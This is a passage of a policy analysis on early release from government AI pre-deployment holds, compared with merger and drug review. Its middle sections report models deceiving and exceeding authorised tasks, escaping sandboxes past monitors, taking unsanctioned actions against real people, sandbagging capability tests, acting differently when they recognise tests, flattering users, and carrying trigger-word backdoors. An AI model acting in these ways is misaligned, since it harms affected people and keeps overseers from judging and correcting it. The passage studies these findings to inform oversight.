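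The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 again interrupted grants of early termination. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating HSR Filings During a Government Shutdown* (2025) explained that the 30-day period kept running because it is set by statute and officials cannot suspend it. Epstein Becker Green's *HSR Filings During the Government Shutdown* (2025) warned that the FTC might not have enough staff at work to review new filings properly. A company could therefore have waited all 30 days without anyone examining its deal closely. A fixed AI hold would have the same weakness unless the government had to confirm that the tests had taken place.

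Early termination continued despite the litigation over the new HSR form. A federal court in Texas struck down the form on 12 February 2026, and on 19 March an appeals court refused to keep it in force while the FTC appealed, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026). The old form returned, though companies could still use the new one voluntarily. White & Case's *HSR rewind* predicted that early termination would survive, and the Federal Register's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) confirms that the agencies were granting it in April.

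The agencies still consider the old form inadequate for modern mergers, but they granted early termination on it for decades, so they evidently did not think early termination required the fuller form.

### What the suspension cost and what it achieved

No published study seems to have measured the suspension's effect on the timing of deals, enforcement or reviewers' workload. The official figures allow a before-and-after comparison, but much else changed in between, including the agencies' leaders and the number and size of deals.

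Grants typically came around the fourteenth day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's own tracking in *Federal Trade Commission Resumes Granting Early Terminations* (2020), so waiting the full period delayed a typical deal by roughly 16 days. Companies made 2,983 requests in fiscal 2022 to 2024. At the earlier grant rate of 78 per cent, about 2,300 of these deals would have left the waiting period early. The real number could be higher, because some companies probably stopped asking. Requests fell from 72 per cent of reported deals in 2019 to 43 per cent in 2023. But many deals would not have closed on the fourteenth day anyway, because the parties were still waiting for financing or approval from another regulator. Nobody knows how many lost the full 16 days, or what the delay cost them.

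It's even less clear what the public gained. Second requests fell from 2.8 per cent of eligible deals in 2016–2020 to 2.1 per cent in 2022–2024, though they might have become more common if the extra days had let reviewers catch more harmful deals. The fall doesn't prove that the days were useless, because overworked reviewers might have issued even fewer second requests without them. But a reviewer with doubts about a deal could always use the whole 30 days, so the suspension added time only for deals that looked harmless.

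The agencies could have tested the value of that time with little extra work. Staff could have recorded the day they would normally have ended the wait for each deal, then counted how many of those deals later drew a second request. Officials running an AI hold could run the same kind of test during its first year. If examiners who had been ready to release a model on the ninth day often found something serious by the thirtieth, that would be good evidence for a uniform wait.

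### Favouritism and the unpublished AI framework

The risk of favouritism, which Slaughter did not give as a reason for the merger suspension, is probably the best argument for a uniform wait in AI, because neither the public nor most developers can see the rules. If officials can release one company's model after nine days and hold its rival's for 30, they can give the first company a three-week lead, and nobody outside can check whether the company earned it.

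Adam Conner made the general version of this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He wrote that President Trump's administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could restrict one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested, release its own. Conner also worried that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release.

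These examples are hypothetical, but Conner gave reasons to take them seriously. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Commerce Department then imposed export controls on the company's models. Conner thought OpenAI, which had signed its own defence contract, would have noticed both actions. A company that has seen a rival punished may comply with a request even if it is officially voluntary.

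The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI neither prove nor rule out favouritism. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration, but researchers had also found a way around its safeguards, which would give an impartial official a reason to act. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without a published standard for judging the decisions, even an honest official can't easily disprove an accusation of favouritism.

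The administration says, both in the executive order and in its denial over GPT-5.6, that it does not license models. If companies are free to release models whenever they like, officials have no early clearance to grant as a favour. But this argument is less convincing because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order.

The secrecy favours some companies even if every official is impartial. Only a handful of companies were at the briefing when the White House presented the framework on 4 August, a source told Nolan. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the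 largest developers and leaves everyone else to work without knowing what the framework says. A company that knows what examiners look for can prepare its tests and safeguards in advance, so it has a better chance of an early release.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who had access to it.

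A uniform wait would stop officials from rewarding a friend with an early release, but they could still punish a critic by classifying its model as covered and leaving out its rival's, or by using export controls after the hold had ended, as they did with Anthropic in June. A wait of the same length can also affect companies differently, as it did in the Heublein takeover fight.

### Harmless releases and published criteria

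A uniform wait delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and delaying a release that would protect people can itself be dangerous. People who run such systems tend to discover this. *FTC and DOJ Suspend Grant of Early Termination for Merger Control Filings* (Stallings, 2021) reports that during the unannounced halt to early termination in January 2021, the agencies made one exception, for a deal involving a company that marketed COVID-19 tests. In March 2021, the agencies clarified that the suspension did not apply in at least two situations after a second request.

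These exceptions were probably sensible, but officials made them without a published rule. A strict AI rule would come under similar pressure the first time it delayed a fix for a model that criminals were using. If the law had no route for urgent cases, officials would have to improvise one, and a company with good contacts would be better placed to ask for it. A narrow written exception for safety patches would leave less room for favouritism than a strict rule that officials quietly broke.

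The delay may also slow a developer's own work, because the reported limits on access could prevent employees from using the model to find security flaws or improve its safeguards. If examiners have finished, thirty days of these limits is a serious drawback of treating everyone alike.

Published criteria could reduce favouritism while still allowing early exit. Conner's proposals go in this direction, with clear processes set by Congress, mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a temporary government power to restrict a model. The coalition also asked for publication rather than a uniform wait.

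Merger regulators already use a public standard for ending waiting periods early, and they publish a notice each time they do so. A similar notice for AI holds could give the dates the hold began and ended, the officials who agreed to end it, and the published ground they relied on. The tests could stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Early clearance depends partly on reviewers' discretion. Two honest examiners can disagree about whether a model is low-risk, and a biased examiner can pass off favouritism as the same kind of disagreement. A company that sues over a 30-day hold might not get a ruling before the hold ends. An overloaded office also has to be able to set requests aside, as the FTC did in 2020 when it granted requests for early termination only "as time and resources allow". It could use that power to ignore requests from companies it dislikes.

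A minimum period would limit the damage. If a hold can last from zero to 30 days, a favoured company can gain up to 30 days on its rival. If no model may leave before the tenth day, the most it can gain is 20, and examiners have at least ten days to notice a problem. The minimum would briefly delay models that could have left sooner, and urgent safety patches would need an exemption.

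## Can reviewers recognise a low-risk model within days?

Every early exit depends on someone judging correctly that a release adds little danger. That judgement covers the model's abilities, such as whether it can plan a break-in that older models could not. It also covers behaviour, meaning what the model does when nobody asks for anything harmful and whether its safeguards stop people who do. Reviewers can compare two models' abilities within days because computers can run most of the tests. Behaviour is harder to judge quickly, since the worst of it may be rare and some models act differently when they recognise a test.

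Reviewers who are short of time will want a simpler signal, such as how much computing power a developer used or what it named the model.

### Training compute

A reviewer could clear any model below the FRONTIER Act's line of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in minutes.

A reviewer who treated 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as the boundary of low risk would have released several leading models in 2026 without a test. In December of that year, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to that post pointed out that the very largest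 models, such as Mythos, could still be above the line, since Kaplan said only "most".

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone could miss capable models, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks objected to the lower threshold when it appeared in Anthropic's draft bill, writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Both could be right, because a lower threshold covers more models, both dangerous and harmless.

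Any fixed line also goes out of date. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after, so it would fall below the lower line in a little over two years. Compute can still help reviewers decide which models to examine first, but a low figure is poor evidence that a model is safe.

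Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by measuring cyber capability directly, but nobody outside the government can check the measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard, which it says would take extra time.

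OpenAI has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks and can add a great deal of ability not reflected in the earlier measurement. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The index scores came from different test set-ups, so small gaps may mean little, but a reviewer who relied on loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 the wrong way round.

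### Version numbers and shared weights

GPT-6.1 Astra looked like one of the "incremental version numbers" that Sacks expected the executive order to spare. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release 6.1 in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

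GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within its limits. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The change was therefore larger than a step of 0.1 suggests, and developers can number their releases however they like.

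Reviewers who assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor can also overestimate its risk. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, more than twelve times the 3.1 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2.

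Mythos 5.2 did not look like an improvement in a different sandbox test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI told models to try to escape while a monitoring program checked their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

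These results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model went outside its limits when nobody had told it to, while AISI measured how well it could do so on instruction. Mythos 5.2 seems better behaved than Mythos 5 and more capable of evading a monitor than older models. Whether that makes it lower-risk depends on who can give it instructions.

Models with identical weights can pose different risks. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, and the public Fable version has the stronger safeguards. Someone who stole a Mythos customer's login might get help that Fable would refuse. An early clearance should therefore specify the safeguards and permitted users as well as the weights.

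### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how far the effects of retraining for one narrow purpose can spread. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained a security flaw that it did not disclose.

The researchers then asked the retrained model about subjects unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

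Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. A reviewer who inspected only the code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless classroom one.

In a further experiment, the training answers contained insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the request. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the word was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. An examiner who did not know the word would probably have passed the model whether the review lasted nine days or thirty.

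Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found the same effect with much smaller changes in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights, and when they trained only a tiny add-on and left the original weights unchanged. A rule that defined a minor variant by how many weights had changed would miss cases like these.

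These datasets consisted largely of harmful examples, and a careful developer would not train on them. But harmless data can cause a milder problem. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The retrained model responded harmfully to roughly 30 per cent of dangerous requests, up from roughly 5 per cent.

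If a fifth of a model's answers are misaligned, a hundred questions will almost certainly reveal it, and examiners can ask that many in an afternoon. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) also reports a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the misaligned models, in some cases before their answers looked wrong. Examiners could check for this pattern quickly if the developer gave them access to the model's internal workings. The experiments are therefore a good reason to test every retrained variant broadly, but they don't show that the testing must take a month.

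### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that passed the company's checks but turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI had already released several updates to the model in ChatGPT and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

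Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and safety tests for serious harms. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

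The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, three days of public use had revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. That night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

More time might not have helped, because nobody was measuring sycophancy. Government examiners testing whether the model would help with cyberattacks would probably have cleared the update too. Expert testers did notice something, but OpenAI discounted them, and early termination could easily repeat that mistake. An examiner who says on the ninth day that a model seems odd has no failed test to cite, while the developer can show that the model passed every test. A rule could let any examiner keep a hold open for a few more days by describing a doubt in writing, even without a number to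 support it.

### What a clean week of tests can establish

In AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code (AISI, 2026).

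The table shows estimates, based on these counts, of how likely examiners would be to see no failures if each run were independent. The bottom row adds a much rarer failure for comparison.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 10 runs | 43 runs | 200 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 runs in 43 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 run in 43 | 79% | 36% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
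| 1 run in 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |

Ten runs would very probably have revealed that Mythos 5 sometimes exceeded its instructions. But if the most severe behaviour really occurs once in 43 runs, examiners who repeated AISI's whole exercise would miss it more than a third of the time. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs could appear every day after release, because customers give a popular model far more than a thousand tasks a day.

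Computers can do many runs at once, so a week may be enough for a thousand. The slow part is working out what happened in each. Examiners often have another AI model read the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. That reasoning is becoming less informative. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

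### Models that recognise tests

The estimates in the table also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. This may not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

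A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to measure when it does act differently by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits and scoring whether treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found that it did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

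The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but in 0.5 per cent of tasks it identifies as tests. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, examiners will see misbehaviour in about 0.7 per cent of runs and have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 200 runs. If the model mistook every test for real work, they would expect ten failures in those 200 runs. These rates are invented apart from the 96 per cent, and the effect would not occur in a model that behaved the same in both settings.

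Bad results are easier to interpret than clean ones. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

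Test recognition matters for early termination because examiners end a hold early only after clean results. They can act on a failure within days, but after a pass they still have to ask whether the model passed because it recognised the test, and three more weeks of similar tests would not answer that.

Better tests might help reviewers recognise a low-risk model within days. Developers and examiners can make simulated tools and data more realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. They can also study how the model behaves in real work, such as during a limited preview with trusted partners. An examiner with access to the model's internal activity could try suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If it didn't change, a week of tests without bad behaviour would be much stronger evidence that the model is low-risk.

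### How long government evaluations have taken

Published accounts of government testing seldom give both a start and a finish date, and those of the GPT-5.6 restriction are no exception.

The fullest early reports came from two joint exercises in late 2024 by AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the US institute reported that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. A reviewer could have seen quickly from this that o1 was not simply equivalent to an older model. But the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In their earlier test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the US institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. OpenAI and Anthropic each released their model anyway, so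 a short government test that found problems did not lead to a longer hold.

The July 2026 incident shows how much longer it takes to explain a result than to find one. AISI published its first report on 4 August and its investigation of the model's behaviour eleven weeks later, on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If this had happened during a thirty-day hold, the hold would have ended well before either explanation was ready.

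AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, once it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). According to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. If examiners skip a version, a fast track that compares each release with the last reviewed model has to allow for an older baseline.

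### Comparisons that gave a quick answer

Developers have also predicted, apparently correctly, that a variant would add little danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the new model was not different enough to need a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities anyway, and that the results supported keeping the same level of protection. The share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 97.3 per cent for Opus 4 to 98.8 per cent for Opus 4.1. No later finding seems to have contradicted the prediction, though few outsiders would have had a reason to recheck it.

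Automated tests suited this case because examiners could give both models the same questions and compare the scores. Anthropic still works partly this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment risk update for Anthropic's November models as a delta, an account of what changed since the previous assessment.

OpenAI tried a more demanding comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so the company had to judge variants that did not yet exist. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The result did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Reviewers could use the same method to clear a group of variants in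 advance. They would need to repeat it as retraining methods improved, because someone may later be able to build a more dangerous version than researchers could in 2025.

Examiners can also compare safeguards quickly. AISI's testers measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Between two generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A skilled team can therefore learn a good deal about new safeguards within days. However, every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, so none would qualify as low-risk if examiners had to find no way past the safeguards. Fast-track reviewers would instead have to check whether the new safeguards were at least as strong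 as those already reviewed.

If examiners had already reviewed Mythos 5.2 for trusted partners, they could limit a review of Fable 5.2, which has the same weights, to its safeguards and its wider group of users. Reviewing Fable 5.2 first would save less work, because tests run with its safeguards in place might have missed abilities that are exposed without them.

A serious weakness of capability comparisons is that a model can score below its real ability. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test along with documents stating that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The researchers designed the situation to produce this behaviour, and nothing suggests that it is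 common in ordinary tests. But a reviewer should be suspicious of a variant that scores much lower than its parent on dangerous tasks and about the same on everything else. Examiners can check by retraining a copy on a few of the dangerous tasks, since a model that was hiding an ability will usually regain it faster than a model that never had it can learn it.

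## What expedited drug approval shows about speed and safety

Governments have reviewed too few AI models to compare quick reviews with slow ones, but drug approval allows that comparison. Since 1988 the FDA has approved hundreds of new drugs through faster routes, and researchers have counted the safety problems found afterwards. Their results suggest that approving a drug on weaker evidence is riskier than reviewing it quickly, and that rushing to meet a deadline may also be risky.

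### What each pathway speeds up

A company usually tests a new drug on people for several years before applying to sell it. The FDA then aims to finish a standard review in 10 months. The table lists five programmes that can bring a drug to patients sooner. The first four rows are based on *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review* (Monge, Sigelman and colleagues, 2022), a study by FDA staff, and the last row is based on the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

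| Programme | Began | What becomes faster | Which drugs qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track | 1988 | Development, through early contact with reviewers | Drugs for serious conditions with an unmet need |
| Priority review | 1992 | The review, with a target of 6 months instead of 10 | Drugs that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | Sale, which begins before the company has proved the benefit | Drugs for serious conditions with a meaningful advantage over existing ones |
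| Breakthrough therapy | 2012 | Development, through intensive advice from senior reviewers | Drugs for serious conditions with early evidence of substantial improvement |
| National priority voucher | 2025 | The review, with a target of 1 to 2 months | Drugs that fit one of five national priorities |

Only priority review and the vouchers shorten the examination itself. Fast track and breakthrough status mainly help a company while it is still testing the drug, though they also let it submit finished parts of its application early. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to find out.

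The FDA's "fast track" is therefore unlike a fast track out of an AI hold. It may not save much time either. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, looked at 340 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2022. The median time from the first human tests to the application for approval was 7.2 years for drugs that used none of the three development programmes. It was 4.9 years with accelerated approval, 5.2 with breakthrough status and 6.6 with fast track. The difference between fast track and no programme was small enough to be due to chance.

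For AI, the closest match to priority review is a team that completes its planned tests in nine days instead of thirty. Accelerated approval is more like releasing the model on the ninth day with half the tests unfinished. Both would count as early termination, but priority review has a much better record with drugs than accelerated approval does.

### How the exception became the usual route

Most new drugs now go through at least one of these programmes. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim reported in JAMA in 2020 that 48 of the 59 new drugs approved in 2018, or 81 per cent, had done so. Monge and colleagues counted each approved use of a drug separately and found that the share rose from 42.3 per cent in 2008 to 74.5 per cent in 2021.

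Companies have put more effort into rare diseases, and treatments for these often qualify for expedited programmes. In Monge and colleagues' sample, 89 per cent of approved uses for rare diseases went through at least one programme, compared with 42 per cent of other uses. But rare diseases can't explain all of the growth, because among conventional small-molecule drugs it seems to have come from treatments for more common conditions.

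Priority can't move applicants far ahead of one another when most of them have it. An AI fast track for minor variants would probably fill up even sooner, because most releases are updates to existing models and developers would shape new releases to qualify. Reviewers would then need enough staff to treat the fast track as their main work.

### Safety problems after approval

Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim published the best-known comparison of expedited and standard drug approvals in the BMJ in 2017. They identified 382 drugs in FDA records from 1997 to 2016, including 135 that had used an expedited pathway. They matched 96 of these 135 with a drug of the same therapeutic class that the FDA had approved by the standard route within three years of the expedited one. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year and the standard drugs 0.68. That is 38 per cent more,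 or roughly one extra change per drug every four years.

The gap was wider for the most serious changes. Boxed warnings (the most prominent kind) and contraindications (which list the patients who should not take a drug) changed 48 per cent more often for expedited drugs. Fewer than 5 per cent of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk. However, the researchers acknowledged that a count of changes does not measure how much each one matters to patients (Brennan, 2017, *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*).

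The study also could not show which kind of speed was responsible, because it grouped the pathways together, and companies often use several at once. In Monge and colleagues' sample, 76 of the 82 uses with accelerated approval also had priority review.

In a 2017 JAMA paper, Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, which alert doctors and patients to a new risk. According to the abstract, which katheride reproduced in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they found 123 such events affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, and only three of the events were withdrawals.

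After adjusting for other features of the drugs, the researchers found that those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of safety events. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The abstract does not link priority review to more events.

Other studies partly support these findings. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs, Associated With More Postmarket Safety* likewise reported more safety changes after accelerated approval but not after the other programmes. A European study of products authorised from 1999 to 2009 found no increase in safety alerts or withdrawals after expedited authorisation, according to *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*. However, the review *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research by Berlin in which drugs with priority review were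 twice as likely to need label revisions. A label revision can be minor, so this does not contradict Downing and colleagues, but the case for quick review is not settled.

The low rate of problems among quickly reviewed drugs is encouraging for early termination. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases sooner, which would mean they can tell which ones are easy. But a 200-day review is more than six times the length of the American AI hold, so it is weak evidence of what anyone can learn in nine days.

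### Approvals close to a deadline

Priority review came with a 1992 law under which drug companies began paying the FDA substantial fees, and in exchange the agency promised to decide on applications by set dates. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

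Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and colleagues argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that the FDA's review deadlines were making drug approvals less safe. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. In those figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs.

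Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The numbers are small, but if timing made no difference, a gap that wide would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, recalled that the FDA responded with its own analysis and said the somewhat higher rate of withdrawals could easily be chance. Withdrawals are much rarer than boxed warnings, so the FDA could be right about withdrawals alone even if the combined figure reflects a real difference. Downing and colleagues, using partly different years and a broader measure, later found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the usual rate of safety events.

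The safety problems may have arisen because the drugs approved near the deadline were harder cases, rather than because reviewers were careless. Reviewers spend longer on drugs that worry them, so those drugs are more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. Neither study can rule out this explanation, and deadline pressure may also have contributed.

An AI hold of up to 30 days would put examiners under the same deadline pressure, with fewer ways to relieve it. The FDA can reject a drug at the deadline or ask the company for more evidence, but Executive Order 14409 provides for neither. Early termination would not help with hard cases, which need an extension like the second request in merger review.

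### Why the comparisons are hard to read

Officials choose which drugs get expedited review, so expedited and standard drugs differ before review begins. Expedited drugs mostly treat more serious illnesses. Doctors accept harsher side effects from a cancer drug than from a hay fever pill, and very sick patients have more medical events of every kind.

Graver illness does not seem to explain the whole difference, though, because cancer drugs had among the fewest safety events in Downing and colleagues' data. Fricker, a reporter for the news site ecancer, wrote that 21.4 per cent of drugs for cancer and blood diseases had safety events, compared with 60 per cent of psychiatric drugs. One possible reason is that a cancer drug's label often lists severe harms from the start, which leaves fewer to add.

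Expedited drugs also tend to be tested in smaller trials. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 300 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A drug tested in a small trial is therefore more likely to have side effects that are discovered only after approval, even if the FDA reviews it with equal care. Yet Pink Sheet reported that drugs with less safety data before approval were not generally more likely to have safety events afterwards.

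The design of a trial may matter as much as its size. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the new drug, so researchers can compare its harms with those of the alternative. Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, described research in which cancer treatments approved without such trials were significantly more likely to need label changes for common side effects. Early reports of randomised trials can also be too favourable. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares early and updated reports of the same cancer trials and concludes that the early ones tend to understate the new drug's harm relative to the alternative, so the errors do not average out across drugs.

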